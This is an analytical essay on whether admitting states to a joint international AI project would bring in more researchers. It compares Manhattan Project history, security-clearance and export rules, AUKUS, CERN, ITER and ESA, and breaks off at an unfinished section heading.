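The Montreal Laboratory opened at the end of 1942. Its core was a group of scientists who had escaped from France in 1940. Two of them, former assistants of the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, had brought with them about 180 kilograms of heavy water. According to Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, this was the only significant stock in 1942. One of the two, Hans von Halban, became the laboratory's first director. The French chemists Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron also worked there.

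Britain had hired these scientists as individuals, and no French government had signed an agreement about the project. Britain's agreement with the United States barred it from telling France anything about the project without American consent. But the scientists expected to go home after the liberation and felt some duty to their country. When Charles de Gaulle visited Ottawa in July 1944, Guéron and his colleagues secretly told him about the bomb. That November, Halban went to Paris with British permission and met Joliot-Curie, who was a Communist. Groves was furious and had Halban kept in North America for about a year. The US Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) covers the French scientists' return home under the heading "New Partnership Strains".

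Goldschmidt and Guéron later helped develop atomic energy in France, which tested its first bomb in 1960. If France had been a member, the governments could at least have agreed in advance on what French scientists were allowed to tell their government. Instead, the scientists had to choose between their employer's rules and their country, and an American general dealt with the consequences. A joint AI project that hired widely from countries outside it could face the same problem when those staff went home.

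### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs came to Britain as a refugee and to the United States as a member of an allied government's team. He had been an active Communist in Germany before fleeing in 1933. After studying at Bristol and Edinburgh, he spent part of 1940 interned as an enemy alien. In 1941 Peierls wanted him for secret work in Birmingham.

Officials hesitated to clear Fuchs and told Peierls not to explain to him what the work was for. Peierls recalled answering that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). MI5, the British security service, asked the local chief constable about Fuchs's politics. The chief constable had heard nothing against Fuchs. He reported that Peierls considered Fuchs trustworthy and that Fuchs said he took only a passive interest in politics. Fuchs got his clearance and later became a British citizen.

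Fuchs was already a Soviet spy when he sailed for America. A Soviet intelligence document dates his recruitment to August 1941, while The National Archives in London give 1942 as the year he offered his services. He reached New York in December 1943 and Los Alamos in August 1944. There he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing it with explosives. Bethe considered him one of the best theoretical physicists in the division. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union much of what he learned.

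No American agency had investigated Fuchs. British officials assured Groves that their security service had cleared every member of the mission, and Groves accepted this. The project gave Fuchs's name to the FBI in March 1944 but never asked it to investigate him or any of his British colleagues. When Fuchs returned for a visit in November 1947, the new Atomic Energy Commission approved him within about two weeks of a British request, again without asking the FBI for a check.

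By then, Fuchs's name had turned up in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a Canadian whom the police had arrested in a Soviet spying case, and on a list of Communists in a captured German document. Both were found only near or after the end of the war, so an American investigation in 1943 might well have found nothing, but one in 1947 would have had a much better chance. Intercepted Soviet messages eventually led investigators to a paper Fuchs had written, and they identified him in September 1949. British police arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March, as the British government's historians recount in *What's the Context?* (2020).

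Groves's mistake was to have only one government check each person. An American file on Fuchs would have taken little work and need not have insulted Britain. In March 1950 the FBI proposed that allied services send a written report on anyone they cleared, along with a questionnaire the person had filled in. A joint AI project could adopt that rule from the start.

It would not have stopped every spy. Soviet intelligence also got information from Americans on the project, including David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (2023) describes Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist who had dealings with a Soviet military intelligence officer.

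### The end of the partnership

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it, according to *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Roosevelt died seven months later. When the British raised the agreement, the Americans could not find their copy. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, referred to naval guns.

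Both wartime agreements were secret, and neither bound the next president or Congress. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act). The law classified all information about developing and making nuclear weapons as "restricted data", which the United States could not share even with allies. The exposure of Fuchs can't have caused this policy, because it came more than three years later, though CNN (2019) described it as an apparent vindication. An earlier spy case may have had some influence. In March 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at the Montreal Laboratory.

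All British government employees had to leave Los Alamos. According to Piccolo, they could no longer read even the reports they had written. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left in April 1947. But Carson Mark, a Canadian government employee, stayed. He headed the Theoretical Division from 1947 to 1973 and became an American citizen during that time. The laboratory could evidently still keep a foreigner it wanted after the partnership between governments had collapsed.

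In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, partly because of the new American law. Penney led the design work, and Britain tested the weapon off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. Fakley thinks the wartime experience greatly helped this programme. Its scientists struggled most with subjects such as plutonium metallurgy, from which the Americans had excluded them. The restrictions had therefore worked to some extent, but they did not prevent a British bomb. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their designs were remarkably similar.

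Most of the refugees whom American universities had hired stayed in the United States. Fermi went back to research in Chicago, Bethe returned to Cornell, and Teller became a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. They had American citizenship and good jobs, and many had no home to return to. Their knowledge therefore stayed in the country, whereas the British scientists took theirs home to a government that wanted its own weapon.

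### Did the agreement add talent?

Admitting Britain to the project brought in at least some people whom the United States could not have hired. In 1944 Britain was at war, and its government controlled where its scientists worked. Penney was at the Admiralty and William Marley at the Road Research Laboratory, and Chadwick needed ministers' help to get such people released. He reported that Los Alamos wanted Sir Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on the physics of explosions, so badly that "anything short of kidnapping would be justified".

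Without an agreement, cooperation broke down in 1942–43 and Britain stopped sending scientists. By March 1943 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had concluded that help from Chadwick and a few others would justify revealing weapon secrets to them. Work on gaseous diffusion suffered most. By the time the British experts returned, the American engineers were committed to tight schedules and could no longer make the major changes the British suggested.

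However, it is less clear that the United States needed the agreement to get the refugees who were on the British team. Bethe and Peierls had shared a house in Manchester in the early 1930s. Bethe then took a job in America, and Peierls stayed in Britain. If an American university had hired Peierls too, he would probably have joined the project years earlier, and nobody would have counted him as a British contribution. The agreement provided some talent that the United States could have recruited in the 1930s but could no longer recruit by 1943.

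Opinions differ on how much the British Mission contributed. Bethe called its work in his division "absolutely essential" and thought that the final weapon might have been considerably less efficient without it. Groves acknowledged that the mission had helped but believed that the United States could have managed alone. Both could be right, because the United States might have built a bomb alone, but a less efficient one. The best evidence that the mission also saved time concerns James Tuck, who suggested shaping the explosives into lenses so that they would compress the plutonium evenly. The physicist Bruno Rossi later said that the plutonium bomb could not have exploded in August 1945 without Tuck's work.

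Britain's most important contribution may have been the calculation by Frisch and Peierls and the reports that followed, which the Americans received two years before the agreement. Even Groves thought there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without Britain's early and continuing interest. The United States got the idea from an ally that shared its research freely, and needed the formal agreement mainly to get that ally's scientists.

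The United States conceded a lot to get Britain's help. Roosevelt gave Britain a veto over using the bomb against other countries, which horrified senior members of Congress when they found out. The United States also helped train the designers of another country's nuclear weapons. In return it got about 70 scientists, some of whom stayed only a few weeks, and other help, such as nickel powder from Wales that the diffusion plant needed.

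A government planning a joint AI project today could not expect to gain as much talent from admitting Britain as the Manhattan Project did. The British government can't order a researcher at Google DeepMind to move to California, and an American company can hire that researcher without asking the British government. Most foreign AI researchers also aren't refugees, so an Indian or French engineer who dislikes the project can go home, which Bethe could not do in 1943.

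The small size of the mission also made things easier. Chadwick and Groves could discuss each of the 19 scientists at Los Alamos by name, find a way round the rules for Rotblat and get a passport for Frisch. The work was also quick, with the bomb ready 19 months after the first members of the mission reached Los Alamos in December 1943. Roosevelt had died three months earlier, but the partnership had not yet had to survive a new prime minister or a debate in Congress. An AI project that took five or ten years could lose its foreign staff halfway through if its agreement had no firmer legal basis than a secret understanding between two leaders.

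## What does membership change for a country's researchers?

The British Mission got into Los Alamos because two leaders had signed a secret paper and an American general trusted Britain's security checks. Governments now have standing agreements and written procedures for giving each other's citizens access to classified work. A state that joined a joint AI project could use them to get its citizens into classified work that no employer could open to them. But joining would not start the process automatically, and a country can be held up at any stage.

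### From an agreement to a desk in the laboratory

The process starts with a general security agreement between two governments. Each promises to guard the other's secret information about as well as its own, to use it only for the agreed purpose and to pass it to nobody else without consent. US law requires similar promises before the country exports weapons or the technical data behind them, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU). A security agreement does not oblige either government to share anything.

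The US government then decides what to disclose. Officials ask whether sharing the information is in the US interest and whether the recipient can and will protect it. Sharing classified military information must also bring a clearly defined benefit to the United States. The decision can vary by subject and by level of secrecy, so Washington might release a Secret training method to Britain but not the Top Secret weights of the model trained with it. DSCU adds that officials must avoid creating false impressions about what will follow. The negotiators of a joint project should therefore settle what the US will disclose before they promise a country that its researchers will see the best models.

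Finally, the home state vouches for the individual. If a British engineer already has a British clearance, the British authorities can officially confirm it to their American counterparts, who can rely on this "security assurance" instead of starting a new investigation. Canada's system shows how assurances depend on the first step. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International security* describes how a Canadian authority negotiates security arrangements with other governments. Canada offers assurances for people who hold clearances from countries with such an arrangement, according to the Government of Canada's *International contract security requirements*. A clearance from any other country does not qualify, however thorough the investigation behind it.

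Without an agreement, the employer has to justify each person's access in an application for a Limited Access Authorization. An older version of the American guidance, DCSA's *Security Assurances for Cleared Individuals and Facilities*, asked the employer to list the exact material the person would see, describe where the safes were in relation to that person, and plan a yearly reassessment. A laboratory could do this for one irreplaceable specialist but would struggle to do it for 200 engineers.

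However, an assurance helps less if the engineer takes a job at an American company. Under US clearance rules, a Briton employed by a Californian company is still a non-citizen who needs the individual permit, except on NATO contracts. Assurances work best for people who remain employed by a British ministry or cleared British company and come to California on an approved visit or assignment. A joint project might therefore have to borrow staff from its members, rather than hire their citizens, to get the full benefit of the members' security agreements.

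The rulebook, as published by eCFR, requires a contractor to get a foreign government's written consent before showing its secrets to citizens of a third country, so every additional member also adds to the number of consents needed. If a training method drew on British and Japanese secrets, the contractor would need consent from both governments before showing it to a German colleague. Nine founding members would need 36 separate agreements to cover every pair (9 × 8 ÷ 2). Many of these already exist, but a single agreement for the whole project, like NATO's, would be much easier to work with.

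Classified material must also cross borders through channels that both governments have approved, with a named official on each side. Couriers may carry nothing above Secret, and the sender must follow up on any receipt not returned within 45 days. These rules were designed mostly for documents and crates, but governments can approve a secure communications plan instead. A project that kept half its computing power abroad, as Forethought proposes, would need such a plan before it could move classified model weights between data centres.

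### Citizens abroad and secrets withheld from members

A home state can vouch for a citizen only if it knows something about them. Suppose an Indian researcher left Chennai at 22 and has spent 12 years in California. The Indian authorities can check school records, family and any police file, but the researcher's employers, debts, friends and foreign contacts are all in the United States. The FBI could investigate those more easily than the Indian authorities could.

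India would have serious difficulty vetting the people the project would most want, because most of its leading AI researchers work abroad. Britain's residence requirement can cause the same problem for British citizens who have lived abroad. A sensible agreement would have the country where someone has been living do most of the checking, and the home state add what it knows.

The leading country may also keep the most valuable information to itself. Britain contributed about $2 billion to the development of the F-35 fighter and was the only partner at the highest level. Even so, the American programme office said in 2009 that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code, and that the United States would make software changes for them at its own facility. Britain still got the aircraft, and British companies got a large share of the manufacturing, but engineers who wanted to work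 on the central software had no right to see it. An AI project could easily do the same, giving members' researchers access to the finished model but keeping the training code and raw weights for Americans.

### AUKUS and people with two nationalities

AUKUS is the defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Its members are among the world's closest allies, so its rules are a good guide to how much access an agreement can provide. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) introduced an exemption that took effect on 1 September 2024, almost three years after the announcement. Approved organisations in the three countries, called "authorized users", can now exchange many kinds of military equipment and technical data, including classified data, without a licence.

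The exemption can also cover Britons and Australians who work in the United States. Some companies asked the Department of State to add these employees so that employing them would no longer require a licence. The department replied that the employees could already qualify, for example by becoming authorized users themselves. This benefit comes directly from an agreement between governments, because no American employer could have created the exemption.

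People with two nationalities get a rule of their own. According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, a British or Australian citizen who is also a national of another country can receive classified military data without a further licence if they:

- work for the British or Australian government or an authorized user, or are authorized users themselves;
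- have a clearance from any of the three governments at the equivalent of Secret or above;
- are in one of the three countries, or are serving in one of their armed forces.

The second nationality can even be that of a country to which the United States refuses to sell arms, such as China. When companies asked about a cleared Australian dual national born in such a country, the Department of State confirmed that this person could receive classified data. A Chinese-born Australian has usually lost Chinese citizenship, but it still counts under the American arms rules. If the department applies the exemption the same way in that case, Australia's membership has solved a problem that Canada's would not have solved for the Chinese-born Canadian at the Californian laboratory.

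Citizens of other countries get much less. An authorized user in Britain would need separate American approval to show classified military data to an Indian employee, even one who had lived in London for ten years and held a British clearance. For unclassified data, a broader exemption covers employees whose only nationalities are those of NATO and EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland. Neither India nor South Korea is on that list, although Forethought would make South Korea a founder of the AI project. Britain could remove the obstacle for the Indian employee by making them a British citizen, which doesn't require American approval.

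The partnership has grown quickly since the exemption began. By December 2025, over 700 organisations in Australia and Britain had become authorized users, according to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). But the United States excludes a list of technologies from the exemption. The department compared three months of licence requests for the two countries with this list and found that about 18% would still have needed a licence. The agreement kept the wait for those licences short, at 16.6 days on average.

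The exemption does not cover Canada. One commenter asked for Canada to be included, and the Department of State answered that Congress had authorised the exemption only for Australia and Britain. Canada has an older exemption, but it covers only unclassified items. Canada's engineers therefore get worse terms than Australia's, even though Canada belongs to the Five Eyes and its defence industry is closely tied to America's.

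For an AI laboratory, the exemption has two large gaps. A Briton employed in California no longer needs an arms licence for most technical data but still needs the individual permit for anything classified, because the exemption does not change the security clearance rules. It also applies only to the State Department's arms rules, while the Commerce Department controls most AI technology. Commerce dropped most of its licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024, but in June 2026 it cut off British and Australian staff, along with all other foreigners, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Members of a joint project would need a promise that covered both departments and that neither could withdraw by letter.

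Australia also had to change its own law to qualify. Since March 2025 it has been an offence to give many kinds of controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit, with exceptions for citizens of Britain, the United States and a list of other countries. The agreement gave Australians better access to American technology, but the new rule, which is much like the American deemed-export rule, made it harder for Australian laboratories to employ Chinese or Indian researchers on controlled work.

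### CERN's staff and visitors

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. It is therefore an example of how membership affects researchers when nobody needs a security clearance.

CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) lists the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 users. Users, who outnumber staff by almost five to one, are visiting scientists who work on CERN's experiments while their home institutes pay them.

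CERN normally recruits staff only from its member and associate member states, although its director-general can make exceptions. Citizens of full members can apply for any post, while citizens of associate members, which contribute less money and have no vote, can generally apply only for fellowships and fixed-term posts. About 900 staff jobs, or 35% of the total, are fixed-term. When Slovenia moved from associate to full membership in June 2025, CERN (2025) announced that the country would get a vote in its Council and that Slovenians would have a better chance of being recruited.

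Despite these restrictions, 21,255 people applied for 213 vacancies at CERN in 2025, about 100 for each. But the best accelerator engineer for one of those posts may have been an American who could not apply. A laboratory that builds one machine over 20 years can probably tolerate missing such a person better than a laboratory competing to train the next frontier model.

Visiting users don't need their home state to be a member. Their institute joins an experiment, contributes money, equipment or labour, and sends its scientists. CERN (2025) counted 12,406 users at the end of 2024, about a third of them from institutes in countries neither members nor associates. American institutes sent 2,101, more than institutes in any member state did. The table compares several countries' figures with those CERN published for the end of 2017.

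| Location of home institute | Relationship with CERN | Users, end of 2017 | Users, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Observer | 1,969 | 2,101 |
| China | Cooperation agreement | 266 | 472 |
| Canada | Cooperation agreement | 179 | 203 |
| South Korea | Cooperation agreement | 151 | 184 |
| India | Associate member since January 2017 | 206 | 158 |
| Russia | Cooperation ended in November 2024 | 1,033 | None listed |

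India became an associate member of CERN after decades of taking part in its experiments. Its scientists became eligible for fixed-term staff posts and fellowships, its companies could bid for contracts, and its government could attend Council meetings. But the number of users from Indian institutes fell by 23% in the seven years from the end of 2017, while the number from Chinese institutes rose by 77% without membership. India was already an associate when that period began, so the figures might miss an initial jump, and the later decline probably has more to do with research budgets than with CERN's rules. The figures also exclude Indians employed by CERN itself or by institutes in other countries. Still, they show no sign that membership brought many more Indian physicists to CERN. India gained access to jobs and contracts, since its researchers could already take part in the science.

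CERN's user system can let in thousands of outsiders only because CERN plans to publish what they find. A secret AI project could run a similar system only for unclassified work, such as safety research on released models. Scientists from states outside the project could then contribute while their own institutes paid them.

Users can lose access to CERN because of a conflict between governments. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's Council decided not to renew its agreements with Belarus and Russia, which ended in June and November 2024 respectively. CERN had counted 22 users from Belarus at the end of 2018, and around 500 scientists at Russian institutes were still involved when the Council made its decision. The scientists at Russian institutes lost their user status, and with it their access to the site, unless they found a post at an institute elsewhere.

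But CERN excluded people based on their employer, not their citizenship. A Russian citizen employed by a German university could continue, whereas an Italian employed by an institute in Moscow could not. The American order of June 2026 went by citizenship, regardless of where people worked. A researcher worried about a future break between governments would therefore want a foreign employer under a rule like CERN's and a foreign passport under one like the American order.

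CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, an international organisation with several member states. The institute had 305 users at CERN at the end of 2024. Ukraine objected, but scientists in Dubna could carry on because their employer belonged to a group of states and not to Russia alone.

Full membership in an international project can protect a country's researchers even more. Russia is one of the seven members of ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. ITER's founding agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and the reactor needs Russian parts. Russia remained a member after 2022 and kept delivering components, and its citizens kept their jobs. The other members got continuity, but they could not remove a partner whose government they had come to regard as a threat. An AI project would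 have to decide in advance whether it preferred continuity or the power to expel a member.

Researchers can also lose access to jobs when their home state leaves a joint project. Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear research community. After Brexit, the British government decided in September 2023 not to rejoin Euratom's research programme, and British citizens could no longer compete for ITER staff posts as nationals of a member. An employer that hired researchers individually would have had no reason to turn them away because of that decision.

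### What members want for their money

Governments that pay for an international project usually want jobs and contracts in return. Both can make the project worse at its work.

ITER divides staff posts as well as construction work among its members. Its agreement tells the director-general to appoint staff on their qualifications, while also considering whether posts are adequately distributed in relation to members' contributions. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. Europeans hold well over half of the posts, because the site is in France and fewer people from Asia and America want to move there. The shares seem to be a loose target, which limits the harm they do to hiring, but a member may pay for influence it doesn't get because its citizens don't take up posts.

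The European Space Agency (ESA) also balances nationalities. According to its vacancy notices, shortlisting gives priority first to internal candidates and then to external candidates from under-represented member states. This doesn't lower the quality of hires when candidates are equally good, but the agency ends up with a weaker employee if a clearly better candidate from a well-represented state never reaches the interview. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

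Joining an AI project with strict national shares could reduce the number of a country's citizens who work on it. Suppose a project with 1,000 researchers filled its posts in proportion to Forethought's equity shares. India would be entitled to fewer than ten posts if it bought no extra equity. About a fifth of the AI workforce in the United States has an Indian degree. Many of those people have become Americans and would not count against India's share, but a laboratory that hired purely on merit would almost certainly employ more than ten Indian citizens.

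Work-sharing has probably done more damage at ITER than the staffing rules. Members contribute mostly finished components, because each wants its own companies to learn how to make the difficult parts. Europe and Japan both made the huge D-shaped magnets. South Korea and Europe each made some of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, which must fit together to within millimetres. Each member's domestic agency places its own contracts, so for years the central organisation could not simply order a supplier to change a design.

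ITER's results have been poor. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start operating the reactor in about ten years. In July 2024 ITER's management postponed the start of research to 2034 and estimated an extra cost of €5 billion. A management review in 2013 had already criticised slow decisions and the poor relationship between the central organisation and the domestic agencies. ITER later set up a joint board and a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

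Work-sharing explains only part of this. Nobody had built such a reactor before, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator stopped assembly for a time. Some vacuum vessel sections arrived with the wrong dimensions, which can happen with a single supplier too. But when one member's part was late or faulty, the project could not easily buy it from someone else.

ESA has a formal rule called industrial return, or geographical return. Each country has a return coefficient, which is its share of the agency's contracts, weighted by their technological value, divided by its share of the funding. A country that pays 4% of the budget and gets 3% of the work has a coefficient of 0.75. The agency's convention originally required corrective action if a country's coefficient fell below 0.8, and members have since raised the target. Managers must therefore consider a supplier's location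 as well as its quality.

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended gradually abolishing this rule, arguing that it splits the industry into too many small suppliers, duplicates capacity and directs money away from the most competitive companies. Ariane 6, a rocket with suppliers in 13 countries, first flew in July 2024, four years late. By then SpaceX, which makes most of each rocket in-house, had been reusing boosters for seven years. The comparison suggests that spreading work across countries holds the industry back, although SpaceX also had better designs, more launches and large American government contracts.

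Defenders of industrial return argue that ESA would have less money to spend without it. Most of ESA's programmes are optional, so each government decides how much to put in, and a finance minister can more easily justify a payment that comes back as orders for local companies. In November 2025 the members promised a record €22.1 billion for the next few years. They might have promised almost as much without the rule, since the war in Ukraine had made European governments want their own satellites. But smaller countries with few space companies would have had a reason to cut their contributions.

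CERN has a milder version. It spends members' contributions mostly through competitive tenders, and companies from countries that have received too little work can win some contracts by matching a slightly lower bid. Many countries still receive too little: in 2025 CERN classed 25 as poorly balanced for industrial services and only ten as balanced. Yet full members left just 0.1% of that year's contributions unpaid. Associates, which have no vote, left 50% unpaid, though a few late payers could account for most of that. Many full members evidently keep paying despite a poor industrial return, perhaps because they value the physics and their vote.

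An AI project would have good reasons to follow CERN here. A government could benefit from its membership through access to models, shares of the profit or a data centre on its territory, none of which affects who designs the training runs. Reserving research posts for members' nationals would do more harm to the project, because a few hundred people might do most of the important work.

### Britain, India and China

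The United States would not start from the same point with every new member.

| | Britain | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security agreement with the US | 1961 | 2002 | None |
| Classified work between companies | Long established | Industrial Security Annex, signed in 2019 | None |
| Arms export rules | AUKUS exemption since 2024 | Licences, usually decided case by case | Policy of refusal |
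| Civilian technology | Few licence requirements since 2024 | Eligible for a major licence exception since 2018 | Strict controls on advanced chips and related technology |

Britain already has everything it needs for the three steps. The British and American governments exchange secrets under the 1961 agreement and have separate arrangements for intelligence and nuclear weapons. If Britain joined an AI project, American officials could decide what to release and begin accepting British assurances within months. The governments would still have to change or waive the clearance rules for Britons on American payrolls.

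India has taken the first step, but has much less experience with the others. Its 2002 agreement with the United States covered secrets exchanged between the two governments. A 2019 annex set out how Indian and American firms could protect each other's classified information. India also buys weapons from Russia, so American officials would probably be cautious about what they released. Indian researchers start with less access than British ones, so membership could change more for them. But the governments would need longer to negotiate it, and India would need a larger system for vetting people in the AI industry.

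China has no general security agreement with the United States, so an American laboratory would have no basis for accepting a Chinese clearance. Since the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, American law has also barred arms export licences for China unless the president grants a waiver. In December 2024 the two countries renewed their scientific cooperation agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

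China and the United States are both full members of ITER, however, and their engineers work in the same buildings because ITER's fusion research is unclassified. If China joined an AI project that kept its research similarly open, its citizens would not need clearances, although the United States would have to relax its export controls. If the weights and training methods were secret, membership might give Beijing votes and profits for years before any Chinese researcher could join the most sensitive work.

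## Which researchers can be reached only through their state?

Hiring through visas and foreign offices might still miss whole institutes, as well as researchers who refuse to leave home, whose government can forbid them to take part, or who are unwilling to help a project that one country controls.

### People and institutes that stay where they are

A researcher who won't leave Seoul or Cambridge can usually work for a foreign laboratory's local office, but not on classified American work. If the joint project were unclassified, a British researcher who refused to move abroad could take a job with it in London. But if governments classified it, the researcher could probably join only if Britain became a member and ran a secure site with staff it had cleared itself.

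Small teams can move together, as the three researchers who started OpenAI's Zurich office did when they left for Meta. A public institute is harder to hire, because much of its value comes from its position in government. A laboratory could recruit half the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and still lack its links to the British intelligence agencies. But a government can lend an institute's help for a particular task without joining a shared project. Britain's institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, although Britain and the United States had no joint AI project.

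A state's permission matters most when its experts hold state secrets. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, can't discuss classified work with a foreign laboratory unless the British government agrees. Admitting a state to the project could bring in a few such experts, much as the Quebec Agreement brought William Penney from the Admiralty to Los Alamos.

### People whose government can forbid them

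The Chinese government already restricts travel by some of its AI specialists, and an American-led project could hardly open an office there. About 41% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS count work in China. Some would move abroad for a good enough job, but the rest are by far the largest group of leading researchers whom such a project could reach only through their state. If China joined, many of them could take part from Beijing or Shanghai, as long as the project was unclassified.

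Democracies might try to use similar powers. Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the United States to accept an international project, including banning their citizens from working on US-based AI projects. If a government were prepared to carry out this threat, the project could keep that country's researchers only by admitting the country.

A government can make its citizens give up work in another country, at least when it threatens them with prosecution at home. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred American citizens and green-card holders from helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

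A British ban on AI work in California would be harder to enforce. Many British researchers there have settled with their families, and the US government could offer them green cards or faster citizenship. Some would obey the ban, but others would cut their ties with Britain, and the British government would permanently lose the people it wanted to use as leverage.

The countries that Forethought expects to bargain with Washington also have too few of the researchers to gain much leverage by threatening to withdraw them. Many more come from India and China, neither of which would be a founding member. The Netherlands could do far more damage by withholding ASML's machines, another threat Forethought lists. A threat to withdraw foreign staff may not worry an administration whose officials have considered barring those staff from frontier models.

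Forethought accepts that such threats look very unlikely today. It expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close, because they would fear losing all their power to whichever country built it first. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up little under its plan. That is a fair point about bargaining, but if a government wouldn't carry out its threat, admitting the country adds no talent, because the researchers would have stayed in their jobs anyway. If the government would carry it out, membership only keeps the talent that government was about to take away.

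### Unease about American control

Second, Forethought argues that researchers from other countries might become increasingly nervous about helping to develop AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant. They might be more willing to help if their own governments shared control. Forethought expects a similar effect on the best American researchers, who might be reluctant to work for a government project but more willing to join it and accept strict security if it were international.

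Researchers sometimes leave on principle, as Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project and Yao Shunyu left Anthropic, but Yao went to another American company. The large number of foreigners in American laboratories suggests that unease about American power has not yet kept many away. That unease could grow if the US government took over the work or repeated its June order.

Forethought's plan might not reassure the researchers who are most worried. Those who fear that an American president might misuse AGI would have to believe that the other members' vetoes and kill switches would work in a crisis. Those who object to American dominance itself would still see much of it, because the United States would make most decisions alone.

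Such a person also cares little exactly which countries join. An Indian researcher who wants a check on American power might be satisfied once Britain, Germany and Japan can block major decisions, even if India stays out. Unease is therefore a better reason to make a project international than to admit a particular extra state.

It may be possible to reassure researchers without admitting any states. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while investors and governments around the world buy shares in them, perhaps up to 20% for any single country. The host government would promise not to seize the companies, which would spread their data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. This could reassure a researcher who mainly fears that one country will take all the profits. It would do less for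 someone worried about American power, because the US government could still block the companies' products and insist on vetting their technical staff.

### The claim that middle powers could call researchers home

Unease about the United States could also help a project that excludes it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes such a project for "AI bridge powers". These are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The memo's 29 authors include a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

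They argue that these countries could "call home" a large proportion of the world's leading researchers, or even a majority. Their main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States or China. The 100 are the most-cited people who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles "machine learning" as of 25 October 2025.

The word "or" makes the figure much less impressive. It combines people who have left their home countries with people who never left, and a country can call home only those who left. A count of this kind would include Bengio, but he has worked in Montreal for decades, so Canada would gain nobody by calling him home. It would also include an American professor at Oxford.

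The memo does not divide the 87 into these groups, but the following table shows one way they might divide. Its numbers are invented except for the 13, which is the memo's 100 minus the 87.

| | Works outside the US and China | Works in the US or China |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from another country | 30 | 50 |
| Comes from the US or China | 7 | 13 |

In this example only 50 researchers could be called home. If the 30 and the 50 changed places, the total would still be 87, but only 30 researchers could be called home. The United States and China could use the same method to make the opposite claim, because 70 of the 100 researchers in the table come from one of those two countries or work there (50 + 7 + 13).

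"Another country" also includes every country, even Russia and Iran, whereas a partnership of ten or fifteen states could appeal only to its own emigrants. The list also favours people with long careers, because citations accumulate over decades. The young engineers who run frontier training may hardly appear on it, and some of the most-cited professors have not trained a large model themselves for years.

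Even for the true emigrants, the argument depends on a bridge-power project providing several things, starting with money. Abecassis and colleagues promise "substantial salaries" but give no figure. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A hundred such bonuses would cost $10 billion, a large sum beside the roughly €20 billion in European Union commitments to AI computing that the memo counts. Many researchers would accept far less for work they believed in, especially those who already have tenure or are rich. But finance ministers would find it hard to defend even $10 million for one public employee.

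Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The memo gives figures for October 2025 in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work as a country's mix of chips. The United States had 1,079,000, almost 14 times the 79,000 held by the other six members of the G7 together. China had 231,000. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, all five together would have less than half of what the United States already had in 2025. The memo argues that good algorithms and a narrow focus can reduce the amount needed, and cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Still, a researcher used to a Californian laboratory's resources would have to accept fewer and smaller experiments.

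Researchers must also want to come back. The memo recommends only a few main sites, fewer than there are member states, so that each has enough leading people. This is sensible, but a Korean researcher in San Francisco might then be offered a job in Paris or Montreal, which would not bring them closer to their parents or let them work in Korean.

Britain needs nobody's permission to offer a British researcher in California a job in London. But a partnership could pay for computers that no single member can afford, and those computers could attract researchers from every country, including non-members. A rich state with few AI researchers might therefore bring a bridge-power project more talent than a poorer state with many. This effect would be much weaker in a US-led project, because American companies already have most of the world's computing power.

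### The Horizon Europe exclusions

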